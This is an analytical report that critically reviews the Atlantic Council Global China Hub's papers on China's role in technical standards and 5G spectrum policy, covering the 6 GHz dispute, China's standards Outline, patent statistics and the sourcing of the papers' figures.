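# The Atlantic Council's Global China Hub on China and Technical Standards

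## The Hub, the bodies that set standards, and China's plan

The Global China Hub is the China programme of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Its subjects include China's part in setting technical standards, which are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together or meet a common requirement. Standards specify the dimensions of cargo containers, how internet traffic is routed, and the signals between phones and masts. Trade gets cheaper when countries agree on a standard; otherwise, manufacturers have to make the same product in several versions. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) gives the example of power outlets.

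Agreement on a standard also enriches some companies more than others. In a paper reposted by the trade association WITA (2020), John Seaman quotes a saying popular in China that third-tier companies make products, second-tier ones make technology, and first-tier ones make standards. In its defence authorization act for 2021, the US Congress ordered a study of how Chinese policy affects the international standards bodies, and the result was CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022).

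### The Hub and its papers

The Atlantic Council describes the Hub's job as tracking the Chinese government's actions and their effects abroad, and producing recommendations "for policymakers in Washington and beyond". An older statement, *Our Mission*, was more pointed, listing three challenges from China's rise, one of them China's "drive to dominate emerging technologies". In a notice for the senior director's job, the Atlantic Council described the Hub's highest priority as helping the United States work with its Asian and European allies on China. The Hub therefore writes as an adviser to one side, which is a good reason to check its sources but not to dismiss its findings.

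Melanie Hart has led the Hub as senior director since 9 September 2024, when Hart joined from the State Department (Atlantic Council, 2024). Before that, Hart ran China policy at the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, and worked there on 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The Hub's 5G papers, published shortly before Hart arrived, cite a 2020 Center for American Progress paper by Hart and Jordan Link as evidence for several of their claims about subsidies and standards bodies.

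The Hub's list of publications on standards is short. Three papers deal with the subject at any length, all from 2024 and all about 5G. Ngor Luong, a nonresident fellow at the Hub, wrote every one of them:

- 12 April 2024, workshop memo: Luong (2024), *Digesting the 2023 World Radiocommunication Conference's outcomes*, on a private workshop in February of that year.
- 22 August 2024, workshop memo: Luong (2024), *Stay ahead together*, on a second workshop, in May.
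- 4 September 2024, report: Luong (2024), *Forging the 5G future*, which draws on the workshops, public events and interviews.

The Hub also held public discussions on the same theme in November 2023 and April 2024. Four more memos in the Atlantic Council's series on Chinese technology cover technology competition in general. Hanna Dohmen wrote three of them, on policies to promote and protect emerging technologies (13 May 2024), China's priorities in AI (18 September 2024) and AI competition in the Global South (20 November 2024). Peter Engelke and Samantha Wong wrote the fourth, a framework for thinking about US-China competition in the Global South (18 October 2024). The commentaries in the series cover TikTok and tariffs.

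Two Atlantic Council units outside its Global China Hub have also written on Chinese standards, and readers easily mistake their work for the Hub's because all of it carries the Council's name. The GeoTech Center interviewed experts and assembled a dataset for *Standardizing the future* (2021). The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) has its own head of China research, according to its *Kenton Thibaut* page, and has worked from Chinese policy documents and country cases. The two units do not always agree with the Hub.

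### Who decides

Most standards are developed in much the same way. Someone, usually a company, proposes a specification, a committee of experts from industry, government and universities debates drafts, and the members of the standards organisation approve the result. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) note in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* that standards organisations are supposed to be commercially and politically neutral, although companies often push for their own patented technology. The organisations differ mainly in who their members are.

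The members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, are states. Companies may join its study groups and submit proposals, but only governments can vote. The study groups produce Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

ISO and IEC, the two large general standards organisations, admit one national body per country. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating bodies that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, holds China's seat, while in many other countries a private institute holds it.

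The members of 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, are companies. They join through a regional standards organisation, seek consensus, and vote only when they can't reach it. In the August memo, Luong describes this as "equal representation by individual companies" and sees a weakness in it, because a government can pay for more of its firms to join.

The Chinese government therefore votes directly in the ITU and through its agency in ISO and IEC. It has no vote in 3GPP, where it has to work through companies. Its means of influence differ by body, so a general claim that China "influences standards bodies" means little.

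The Hub's papers also blur the distinction between allocating radio frequencies and setting technical standards for the equipment that uses them. Besides hosting the study groups, the ITU runs the World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC), which allocates frequencies. The Broadband Commission, a body linked to the ITU, explains that a WRC meets every three to four years to review the Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of spectrum, and follows an agenda set by the ITU's Council. The 2023 conference in Dubai brought together 163 nations. Delegates decide which services may use which frequencies, such as whether a band is open to mobile networks or remains with satellites. National regulators then decide who may transmit in their own countries. The companies in 3GPP, not the WRC, write the standards for how a 5G phone encodes a signal or hands a call from one mast to the next.

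Luong's August memo describes a case in which the ITU and 3GPP made different decisions. At the 2015 conference, the ITU declined to study the 28 GHz band, which the United States was testing, and gave priority to 26 GHz, which China, Europe and Africa supported. 3GPP then adopted a "tuning range" wide enough for the same equipment to work at 26 GHz in Europe and at 28 GHz in the United States. Luong cites this as evidence that the ITU can speed up the adoption of a band, but it is at least as good evidence that a country can lose at the conference and still get the equipment it wants, because 3GPP makes the decisions about equipment.

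Spectrum treaties and technical specifications are connected. If many countries open the same band to 5G (spectrum harmonization), manufacturers can sell one design to all of them, and those already building for that band gain most. Companies also lobby their governments before a WRC. But when the Hub advertised its April 2024 discussion, *Recommendations for US policymakers to compete with China's 5G ambitions*, it wrote of "global spectrum standards", which merges a treaty among states with a specification among firms. Chinese diplomacy at a WRC is very weak evidence of Chinese influence in 3GPP, and patent counts are no evidence of votes at a WRC.

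### How a standard earns money

Companies make money from standards mainly through patents. Suppose 3GPP's members adopt a technique for correcting errors in a radio signal, and a company holds the patent on it. Every maker of a phone that follows the standard then has to use that technique, and so needs a licence to the patent, which is called a standard-essential patent. The owner normally promises in advance to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limits the price but leaves room for dispute. A royalty of one dollar a phone on 300 million phones earns the owner 300 million dollars, even if it manufactures nothing.

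Owning essential patents also lowers a company's licensing costs. Large equipment makers usually license their patents to one another and pay only the difference, so a company with many essential patents pays its rivals less than a company with none, which has to pay all of them.

Patent owners declare which of their patents are essential to a standard, and the standards body does not check. Companies have reason to declare generously, because a long list helps in negotiations. The Chinese shares of 5G patents that Luong reports may therefore differ from the shares of patents that are actually essential.

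### China Standards 2035

China used standards defensively in the 1990s and early 2000s. As Sheehan and colleagues recount, the government deliberately wrote domestic standards that differed from international ones to keep foreign technology out. Reforms that began in 2014 loosened state control slightly and let associations outside the government write standards too. The China Standards 2035 project continued these reforms.

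Luong treats "China Standards 2035" as a published plan. The September report says that in this plan the government encouraged firms to gain influence in international standards organisations, "including by influencing the process for spectrum allocation". The footnote cites a January 2018 article in the newspaper *Economic Daily* whose headline says that China Standards 2035 *will be* released, so the article is weak evidence of what the plan contains.

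Sheehan and colleagues instead describe a multiyear research project under the Standardization Administration. Other ministries and local standards bureaus, which expected to lose their own power to set standards, fiercely resisted its recommendations.

A Chinese government document largely settles the matter. In March 2020 the Standardization Administration of China (国家标准化管理委员会), in its work plan for the year, *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), ordered a drafting group to write a national strategy outline. The group was to consult widely and make full use of the research results from the "China Standards 2035" *project*. So two years after the newspaper article, the agency in charge still called it a project and was using its results for a document with a different name.

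The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published that document, the National Standardization Development Outline (*国家标准化发展纲要*), on 10 October 2021. The Chinese text has thirty-five numbered points and never mentions China Standards 2035, though it sets 2035 as the date for a standards system that is internationally compatible, driven by the market and guided by the government. The official record contains a research project and the Outline, which drew on it, but no published plan called China Standards 2035. The Outline is therefore the source to cite for what China's leadership decided.

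Most of the Outline concerns China itself, from farming and food safety to care for the elderly. By 2025 the leadership wanted standards to come from the market as much as from the government. It also wanted the average time to write a national standard to fall below 18 months (the 2020 work plan had aimed for 24). At least half of the state's research projects on key general-purpose and applied technologies were to yield results for use in standards. AI, quantum information and biotechnology are listed first among the fields for study. The leadership also promised rewards for important technical standards that qualify and called for improvements to the system of standard-essential patents, two provisions that matter for the argument about patents and subsidies.

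According to Sheehan and colleagues, Chinese officials use standards to upgrade industry as well as to make products compatible, which is the main purpose of standards elsewhere. Officials set requirements high to force manufacturers to improve. The researchers argue that a standard written too early risks locking producers into technology that soon goes out of date.

### The 85 percent target

The Outline's target of 85 percent alignment between domestic and international standards has been widely cited. Luong's September report wrongly says that China "updated its policy on standards" and called for this alignment in 2022. The text cited in Luong's own footnote is dated 10 October 2021 and contains the target. The 2022 date may have come from a later action plan for carrying out the Outline, issued by sixteen government departments, which NEDO's *16部門が「国家標準化発展綱要」の貫徹実行について文書を印刷配布* translates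 into Japanese.

The *National Standardization Development Outline*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that by 2025 "the conversion rate of international standards will reach more than 85%". Sheehan and colleagues take this to mean that China would align 85 percent of its *domestic* standards with international ones. But the Chinese phrase, 国际标准转化率, points to the share of international standards that China has turned into standards of its own. A country could convert nearly every international standard and still have thousands of domestic ones with no foreign counterpart.

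The target appears to be about adopting international standards in China, though neither "alignment" nor "conversion" makes the direction clear. If it meant converting Chinese standards into international ones, it would be a much more aggressive plan, aimed at export. The Chinese word for conversion can have that sense, and the 2020 work plan also speaks of converting China's strongest technical standards "towards the international". But the plan puts the conversion *of international standards* under a separate heading, on adopting them, and defines the task as getting advanced and suitable ones applied in China. The measure is also older than the Outline. In *装备制造业标准化和质量提升规划* (2016), a plan for equipment manufacturing, China's quality, standards and industry authorities reported a conversion rate above 70 percent as a sign that the industry had moved closer to international practice.

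China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026) reports the market regulator's figure for the end of 2025 and describes it as the conversion of international standards into domestic ones. China adopted 1,510 international standards that year. The regulator separately reported that China led the writing of 285 international standards, up 26.7 percent on the year before, and submitted 505 new proposals, up 15.8 percent. The target was about adoption, and China met it by the government's own count.

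It is harder to say how much the 88.9 percent is worth. Sheehan and colleagues warned in 2021 against giving the number much weight, because officials can adjust what counts as an international standard and what counts as alignment. The conversion rate also goes up when a Chinese company gets its technology into an ISO standard and China then adopts that standard at home. This appears to account for only a small part of the 2025 total, since the 285 standards China led that year would make up less than a fifth of the 1,510 even if China adopted all of them the same year.

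Other parts of the Outline show that China's leadership does want to export standards. Point 23 calls for Chinese standards in several languages, with translations for bulk commodities and overseas construction contracts. Point 22 calls for closer work on standards with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Point 24 sets up a project to raise the international standing of Chinese standards and make them compatible with the international system. None of these points includes a percentage.

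## Expert workshops on 5G and the contest over radio spectrum

Luong's three papers on 5G are more about radio spectrum than technical standards. They focus especially on a band around 6 GHz that China wants for mobile networks and the United States has opened to Wi-Fi.

### How the Hub made the papers

The Hub held a workshop with policy and industry experts in February, two months after the 2023 WRC (WRC-23) closed, and another in May with technology developers, network operators and security experts. Luong's April and August memos summarise the discussions without naming the participants or saying how many there were. Neither memo mentions a disagreement. Luong's September report draws on interviews with regulators and industry experts, but none of its 113 footnotes cites an interview, so readers can't tell what the interviewees contributed.

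Private workshops are a reasonable way to learn what worries the people who build and regulate networks, who may speak more freely if they aren't named, but they are poor evidence of what the Chinese government intends. Without a list of participants, readers also can't check whether the participants had a stake in the answers.

The speakers at the Hub's public events on 5G give some idea of the circle of people it draws on. The main speaker at the first event was Brendan Carr, then a commissioner of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial spectrum in the United States. The panel included a vice president of the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, according to the Atlantic Council's *Exploring China's global agenda on spectrum policy and 5G/6G* (2023). For an event in April 2024, the Atlantic Council invited a State Department official, a RAND researcher, a vice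 president of the network company Ciena and the head of an industry coalition. Officials and think-tank researchers spoke at the Atlantic Council's launch of the September report. No listed speaker at any of these events came from a Wi-Fi or satellite company, or from a government in the Global South.

Luong's central warning, that the United States risks developing 5G "in isolation", is thinly sourced. The footnotes in both later papers lead back to the April memo, which gives no source for it. Elsewhere in the September report, Luong attributes much the same fear to commercial users of spectrum, citing a February 2024 article by CTIA. CTIA is a trade association that represents companies including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, according to GSMA (2025), the worldwide body for mobile operators.

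Many of the report's figures also come from CTIA or from papers on its website. The report cites an Accenture paper on the site for its statement that government users occupy 61 percent of the spectrum between 3 and 8.4 GHz, and another for its map of national policies on 6 GHz. The count of nearly 50 countries with 5G in the lower 3 GHz band comes from CTIA itself, as does the evidence that federal agencies underuse parts of the 7/8 GHz band. Both memos rely on a filing by Nokia, which sells network equipment, for the claim that 7/8 GHz would serve about as well as 6 GHz.

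These organisations want more licensed spectrum. At an event run by CTIA, its president asked for at least 400 more megahertz by 2027, and Nokia's strategy chief said that "Licensed spectrum is better." Their figures may still be right. Readers can check claims about who holds a band against public records, but calling a band "underused" is a judgement, made here by organisations that want the band.

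CTIA gave the Atlantic Council between $250,000 and $499,999 in 2023, and Nokia gave between $25,000 and $49,999, according to the Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024). Neither appears in the *2022 Honor roll of contributors* (2023) or the *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026). The lists cover the whole Council and don't link gifts to projects, and Luong's papers name no sponsor, so there is no evidence that CTIA paid for the workshops. The Council also had donors on both sides of the 6 GHz dispute. Meta and Google, which had lobbied for Wi-Fi in the band, each gave more than CTIA in 2023. Council reports such as Watts's *A Framework for an Open, Trusted, and Resilient 5G Global Telecommunications Network* (2020) carry a standard disclaimer that donors do not determine their conclusions. Still, Luong's readers should have been told that the source of so many figures was a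 donor. CTIA and Qualcomm also donate to CSIS, another Washington think tank, so the CSIS spectrum papers that Luong cites have the same connection, though they appear to be separate evidence.

### The dispute over 6 GHz

Low frequencies travel far but carry little data, while frequencies above 24 GHz carry a lot of data over short distances. Mobile operators value the frequencies in between, which offer decent speed with fewer base stations than the high frequencies need. They also prefer licensed spectrum, because exclusive use makes a long-term investment safer. Unlicensed spectrum, which Wi-Fi uses, is open to anyone within technical limits, and this keeps the cost of entry low.

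In 2020 the FCC opened the whole 6 GHz band, from 5,925 to 7,125 MHz, to unlicensed use, but in mid-2023 China reserved the upper part, from 6,425 MHz, for 5G and 6G. China's industry ministry said the decision would help in "stabilising the expectations of the 5G/6G industry", Mobile World Live reported. Luong describes China as the first country to *license* the band, but the ministry had only allocated it to a type of service, a step that comes before licensing operators. *6 GHz, 6G, and the Battle for Global Spectrum Alignment* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the ministry authorised an industry group to run 6G field trials in the band in May 2026.

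Luong writes that China reportedly held more than fifty bilateral meetings at WRC-23 to win support for harmonizing the band. The source is a Chinese news article relaying the ministry's own account, and the ministry has reason to present its efforts favorably. Luong's August memo describes China as campaigning for "sub-6" GHz spectrum, meaning frequencies below 6 GHz, but the September report describes it as campaigning for 6 GHz. Both versions use the same footnote.

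China was one of many parties interested in the 6 GHz band. GSMA's *MWC Shanghai*, published before the conference, called it the largest remaining block of mid-band spectrum that licensed mobile could get, and European governments brought their own proposal for the upper part. Watson's *Band profiles updated following WRC-23* describes a band that both the mobile and Wi-Fi industries badly wanted.

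Paoletta (2024), in *WRC'23 Results*, sets out what the delegates agreed, and which nearby frequencies they will consider at the next conference, WRC-27:

| ITU region | Upper 6 GHz identified for mobile networks at WRC-23 | 7/8 GHz frequencies under study for WRC-27, in whole or part |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East, Africa | 6,425–7,125 MHz | 7,125–7,250 and 7,750–8,400 MHz |
| Americas | 6,425–7,125 MHz, in Brazil and Mexico only | 7,125–8,400 MHz |
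| Asia-Pacific | 7,025–7,125 MHz; the rest only in Cambodia, Laos and the Maldives | 7,125–8,400 MHz |

Most of the 6 GHz result follows from the agenda, which delegates had settled in 2019. PolicyTracker explains that the agenda offered 6,425–7,025 MHz to the region containing Europe and Africa, and only the top 100 MHz of the 6 GHz band to the whole world. Three small countries in China's region went beyond this offer. Chinese diplomacy may have won votes in Africa or the Middle East, but Luong gives no example of a government that changed its position.

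Despite the term "harmonization," the decision also leaves countries free to choose among the band's permitted uses. Identifying a band for mobile "does not establish priority" or exclude its other permitted uses, according to ITU's *Resolution 220 (WRC-23)* (2023). The United States can keep using the band for Wi-Fi, and the State Department counted the outcome as a success. Identification still has commercial effects. PolicyTracker notes that it often encourages regulators to auction a band, and GSMA called the decision a "critical developmental trigger" for equipment makers, as quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *WRC-23 concludes with decisions on low-band/mid-band spectrum and 6G (?)*.

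### Would the United States be isolated?

Luong's argument about costs runs as follows:

1. Many countries open the upper 6 GHz band to licensed mobile networks, and the United States does not.
2. Harmonization spreads the cost of developing a radio over all those countries, so each unit gets cheaper.
3. Huawei and ZTE, the two big Chinese vendors, benefit because their large home market uses the same band. Chinese operators already had 3.2 million 5G base stations by September 2023.
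4. Equipment for American bands sells in smaller numbers and costs more, so buyers elsewhere have less reason to choose it.

The second step is sound, and the ITU's resolution gives economies of scale as a reason for harmonizing. The fourth is weaker. Luong reports that the United States has no domestic maker of radio access equipment, the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the network. The "trusted vendors" whose costs are supposed to rise are mainly Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Like Huawei, all three can sell 6 GHz equipment in every country that opens the band. They lose scale only on equipment they build specially for the United States. American operators would pay the extra cost, which Luong doesn't estimate.

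A simpler worry in the April memo is that American operators will have less mid-band spectrum than Chinese ones. That would be true even if no other country followed China.

The United States lost its case for the 28 GHz band in 2015 but still got compatible equipment through 3GPP's "tuning range". A radio's filters, amplifiers and antennas work across a span of frequencies, and software selects the channel. If two bands are adjacent, as 26 and 28 GHz are, a manufacturer can build one radio for both, and countries get most of the savings of a common band even though they use different bands.

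Luong explains in the August memo that a tuning range had already helped with 28 GHz. The September report omits this when Luong recounts the 2015 defeat and concludes that Washington must coordinate more closely with the Global South. Elsewhere in the report, Luong uses the idea of a tuning range to argue that the United States could open 7/8 GHz, the Hub's preferred band, and share equipment with countries that use 6 GHz.

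The precedent may not fully apply. In 3GPP's specifications, the 26 and 28 GHz bands together run from 24.25 to 29.5 GHz, so the highest frequency is about 22 percent above the lowest. For the range from 6.425 to 8.4 GHz, the difference is 31 percent, which is harder for one radio to cover. American operators would also need permission to transmit somewhere in that range, so the risk of isolation depends heavily on what Washington does with the frequencies just above 6 GHz.

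### Loans for Huawei and ZTE equipment

Luong also attributes the reach of Chinese vendors to credit. A Chinese state bank lends to a foreign government or operator, which spends the money on Huawei or ZTE equipment. The vendor gets paid early, and the bank carries the risk of default. A private company that finances its customers alone carries that risk itself. The American manufacturer Lucent extended over $7 billion in credit to its customers in the 1990s and took a large loss when they failed to repay.

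Luong cites 157 loan-backed projects involving Huawei or ZTE in 58 countries between 2000 and 2021, using figures from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance. Africa had 89 of them, Asia 29 and Europe 24, and Russia received such loans most often. This is good evidence that lending for Huawei and ZTE projects is widespread, but much weaker evidence about 5G, since the first commercial 5G networks opened only in 2019 and, as Luong acknowledges, many of the projects were for earlier generations. Luong thinks these projects prepared the ground for 5G. That is plausible, because early 5G networks ran on top of existing 4G networks, which favoured the companies that had built the 4G networks.

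Two bigger sums in the September report are unreliable. Luong writes that Huawei "received more than $75 billion" from the Chinese state, but the Wall Street Journal, one of the two sources cited, reported that Huawei had access to *as much as* $75 billion, including credit lines and tax breaks. Luong also describes a $1.4 trillion programme of 2020 as paying for Huawei's networks around the world, but that was a plan for infrastructure inside China.

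The Hub suspects that equipment sales and spectrum diplomacy reinforce each other, since a country with many Huawei base stations has reason to favour the bands they use. Luong could have tested this by comparing the borrowers in AidData's data with the countries that supported mobile use of 6 GHz at WRC-23, but none of the papers makes this comparison.

### What became of the strategy

The September report ends with a strategy of investing at home, protecting against Chinese influence, and acting with allies. The US government has since taken several of the steps Luong recommended, though one of the laws involved also closed off most of the spectrum Luong wanted opened.

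Luong wanted faster studies of two bands that federal agencies use, the lower 3 GHz band (3.1 to 3.45 GHz) and the 7/8 GHz band (7.125 to 8.4 GHz). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages federal spectrum, was already working on both. The main difficulty is military use. Military satellites use 7.25 to 8.4 GHz for communications that must withstand jamming.

Studies alone would not have allowed the FCC to auction the bands, because its authority to hold auctions had lapsed in March 2023. Luong reports the lapse but does not recommend restoring the authority. In the July 2025 budget law, Congress restored it until 2034 and ordered the auction of 800 MHz of spectrum. CTIA's *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025) called that direction "so critical".

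The same law excludes 3.1–3.45 GHz and 7.4–8.4 GHz from auction, which rules out all of Luong's first band and 1,000 of the 1,275 MHz in the second. The remaining 275 MHz, from 7.125 to 7.4 GHz, borders the 6 GHz band, and in December 2025 President Trump directed agencies to prepare to move federal systems out of that spectrum. One radio could cover 6.425 to 7.4 GHz, where the top frequency is only 15 percent above the bottom, a smaller gap than in the 26/28 GHz case. The tuning range therefore looks more practical than it did in 2024, but American operators would get only 275 MHz from it, compared with the 700 MHz China has reserved.

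Luong also asked for more research money in three areas. The first was dynamic spectrum sharing, in which military and commercial users take turns on the same frequencies. The government had planned 12 to 18 months of research, but an outside estimate Luong cites put usable technology five to seven years away, in 2029 at the earliest. The second was "standalone" 5G, which needs no underlying 4G network and would make it easier for countries with older Huawei equipment to switch suppliers. The third was open radio access networks, which let operators combine parts from different makers.

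**Protecting against Chinese influence.** The first request was for full funding of "Rip and Replace", the FCC programme that reimburses telecom companies for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment, which was about $3 billion short. Of all Luong's recommendations, this one has the clearest result. Congress closed the gap in December 2024, when the defence authorization act for 2025 let the FCC borrow the money against proceeds from later spectrum auctions.

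Luong also wanted the United States to keep warning other governments about Chinese equipment. The results were mixed in 2024. Costa Rica excluded Huawei from its 5G contracts, but a court suspended the exclusion. Germany set a deadline of the end of 2026 for removing Chinese parts, but according to the headline in Luong's footnote, this covers only the core network and not the far more numerous antennas and base stations.

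Such warnings need solid evidence, and some of Luong's is weak. The September report states that Vodafone found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment. Vodafone disputed that account when Bloomberg published it in 2019, saying that the "backdoor" was Telnet, a common diagnostic protocol, and that outsiders could not have reached it from the internet. The remaining request in this part, for more transparency in standards bodies, is based on counts of patents and proposals.

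Luong advised Washington to agree on bands with its allies early and to build partnerships in the Global South. The report's best precedent is from 1997, when American officials assumed that Britain and Germany would support them on spectrum. When they did not, the officials protected the GPS band by winning over developing countries through the ITU's regional organisations.

Europe is again an obstacle for the Hub, which wants the United States to champion the 7/8 GHz band. Before WRC-23, European governments attached five conditions to their support for mobile networks in upper 6 GHz. One was that the conference not approve studies of bands between 7 and 30 GHz where mobile use could endanger European space and government systems. The 7/8 GHz band falls in that range. Delegates still put it on the agenda for WRC-27, but with a 500 MHz gap in the region that includes Europe. Hogan Lovells'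 *International radio regulations refresh 2023 edition* lists 4.4–4.8 GHz and 14.8–15.35 GHz as the other candidates for mobile. Luong's August memo includes the lower 3 GHz band among those up for study, but that band isn't on Hogan Lovells' list.

The allies have not agreed on how to use the 6 GHz band either. Canada and South Korea kept it unlicensed, as the United States did. In the European Union, the dispute over whether to use it for mobile networks or Wi-Fi was still fierce in May 2026, when China approved its 6G trials, according to CnTechPost's *China approves 6G trial frequencies in race for next-gen networks* (2026).

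China will host WRC-27 in Shanghai in October and November 2027. The host usually supplies the chair, who can guide the search for a compromise, though China will still have only one vote. The conference could also enlarge the 6 GHz group without any new study. Ericsson notes in its slides that more Asian countries may propose adding their names to the footnote that Cambodia, Laos and the Maldives joined in Dubai.

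## What counts of patents, proposals and votes show

Luong bases the request for more transparency in standards bodies on figures for patents and participation. According to the September report, Chinese firms own 36 percent of 5G standard-essential patents and American firms own 14 percent. Huawei has sent 3,098 engineers to 5G standards meetings, filed 19,473 technical contributions, and introduced more than 2,000 proposals to ITU study groups.

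All four numbers date from 2020 or earlier, and all but the ITU figure come from IPlytics, a Berlin patent-data firm now owned by LexisNexis. Luong cites a July 2019 IPlytics report for the patent figure. Luong cites Hart and Link's *There Is a Solution to the Huawei Challenge* (Center for American Progress, 2020) for the figures on engineers and contributions, and that paper cites a later edition of the same IPlytics report.

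### The 1,529 patents

Luong writes that Chinese firms owned 1,529 standard-essential 5G patents, "or 36 percent" of the total, which would be about 4,250.

IPlytics' own figures from 2019 rule that out. Pan's *China leads global race in key 5G patents*, an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports 1,554 patents for Huawei, 1,427 for Nokia and 1,316 for Samsung. Those three companies alone have 4,297, which leaves no room for Qualcomm, Ericsson, LG or ZTE. Mondaq's *China leads 5G patent race* puts Huawei's share of the world total at 15 percent at the end of April 2019, so 1,554 patents would imply a world total of roughly 10,400.

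So 1,529 is almost certainly Huawei's count alone, taken a little earlier than Pan's. Luong's August memo credits the same numbers to a Wall Street Journal article of February 2019, which fits the earlier date. Luong seems to have paired Huawei's count with China's percentage, since 36 percent of about 10,000 patents would be around 3,600. The mistake appears in both papers. It makes China look weaker than IPlytics found it to be, which suggests carelessness rather than bias.

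"Owned" is also too strong, because VentureBeat's *China dusts the U.S., Finland and South Korea* (2019) describes the IPlytics data as patents that companies had applied for. China had 34 percent in March 2019, South Korea had 25, and the United States and Finland had 14 each. In another 2019 ranking, IPlytics counted more than 2,100 applications by Huawei, of which patent offices had granted 608, according to International Business Times' *Infographic*.

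### Declared patents and essential ones

Owners declare these patents themselves, and they have a legal reason to declare early and widely. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) explains that courts have restricted the enforcement of patents declared late, so many companies now declare at the earliest stage.

Checking whether patents are core to a standard can greatly reduce the count. IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei or Samsung* (2021) reports that two patent consultancies, Amplified and GreyB, examined 10,763 granted patent families (a family is the set of patents covering one invention in different countries). They judged 2,893 of the families, about 27 percent, to be core to the 5G standard.

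Patents from different countries apparently fail the check at different rates, which changes the national shares. In *Determining which companies are leading the 5G race*, the law firm Bird & Bird applied an essentiality filter to the declarations and found that it would "reverse the widely reported view" of a Chinese lead. That result is also an estimate, because someone has to judge whether each patent matches the standard, and experts disagree.

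A count by China's patent office differs from IPlytics' mainly in the American share. Beijing Review's *China takes global lead in number of declared 5G patents* (2022) reports 39.9 percent of declared families for China and 34.6 percent for the United States. IPlytics put the American share at 14 percent three years earlier, and much of the difference is probably due to method. The US patent office also looked at 5G filings and recommended "caution" about media claims of dominance, according to IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *USPTO*.

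The totals have grown enormously since the figures Luong uses. By October 2025, patent offices had granted more than 66,000 active families that owners had declared essential to 5G, and owners had declared over 100,000 in all. LexisNexis ranks the five leading owners as follows:

| Company | Rank by granted families | Rank by patent value | Rank by technical contributions to 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|
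| Huawei (China) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qualcomm (United States) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ericsson (Sweden) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| LG Electronics (South Korea) | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The value ranking, which uses citations and the number of countries a patent covers, puts Qualcomm ahead of Huawei, though both are near the top on every measure. Of the fifty largest owners, LexisNexis (2026) counts 14 with headquarters in China and nine in the United States. Huawei's position as a leading 5G patent owner is well established, but the claim that Chinese firms hold two and a half times as many *essential* patents as American ones is not well supported.

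### Engineers and contributions

The 3,098 engineers can't all work on standards full time. In the sentence before that figure, the Center for American Progress reports, based on interviews, that 400 Huawei employees work full time on standards contributions. It also reports that full participation in 3GPP costs about $300,000 per engineer per year. At that rate, 3,098 full-time engineers would cost about $930 million a year, and 400 would cost about $120 million. The larger number presumably includes everyone who attended a meeting over several years.

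Luong also cites the paper for the claim that the Chinese government pays for its firms to take part. The paper makes this claim but names no subsidy programme. The 2021 Outline promises rewards for important technical standards, which makes such payments plausible but doesn't show how much money reaches 3GPP participants.

Contributions are the documents that companies submit to 3GPP's working groups. Some propose a new technique, while others correct an error or tidy the wording, and many fail. A count of submissions therefore measures effort. Acceptance is a better measure, and the market research firm ABI Research has published figures for it, which IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *ABI Research* (2023) reproduces. The last column is calculated from the other two:

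| Company | Contributions | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| Samsung | 16,464 | 3,548 | 22% |

About two-thirds of Huawei's contributions did not win approval, so the raw count overstates its influence. But the same is true of its rivals, and Huawei's approval rate is the highest of the five. Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia lead in 5G contributions* reports an earlier comparison by the research firm Strategy Analytics, which ranked Nokia first on approval rate and Ericsson first on chairmanships. Neither comparison supports the idea that Huawei submits masses of worthless contributions to 3GPP.

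Luong left out a better statistic from the same Center for American Progress paper. As of January 2020, Chinese companies had made 32 percent of the contributions that 3GPP approved for 5G, and American companies 14 percent. That figure also comes from IPlytics, in a study for the German economy ministry. Bird & Bird's *The BMWi should not rely on the IPlytics 5G Report* criticizes the study for treating declared patents as essential ones, but that objection doesn't apply to the count of approved contributions. The count is the strongest number available for the Hub's argument. However, it treats a small correction and a major invention as equal, and it would be much the same if Chinese firms had simply done good engineering.

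The paper credits Qualcomm with 1,994 contributions by November 2019, about a tenth of Huawei's total. In the ABI Research data, Qualcomm's total is more than two-fifths of Huawei's. Either Qualcomm narrowed the gap very quickly, the two counts covered different things, or the 2019 number is wrong.

### Proposals to the ITU

Luong links the 2,000 proposals Huawei made to the ITU with the tenure of Houlin Zhao, a former Chinese telecom official who was the agency's secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. The two articles in the footnote appeared in 2020, so they can't cover his whole tenure. Luong also gives no figure for the years before Zhao, so the count doesn't show that the pace increased.

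In 2015 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, publicly told Zhao to do the ITU job well but also to "simultaneously care about China's development" and promote its standards. The Center for American Progress calls this an order. The remark shows what the premier hoped for, but not what Zhao did. A secretary-general has no vote on a standard. Zhao ran unopposed, and in 2022 the United States successfully campaigned for an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed him.

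Luong adds that Chinese participants "often make dozens of low-quality proposals" in the ITU's standards sector, ITU-T, because the government pays a subsidy for each. This makes the 2,000 figure weaker evidence of influence. Luong's source is *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), in which Sheehan and Feldgoise wrote more cautiously that Chinese participants "are said to" make such proposals.

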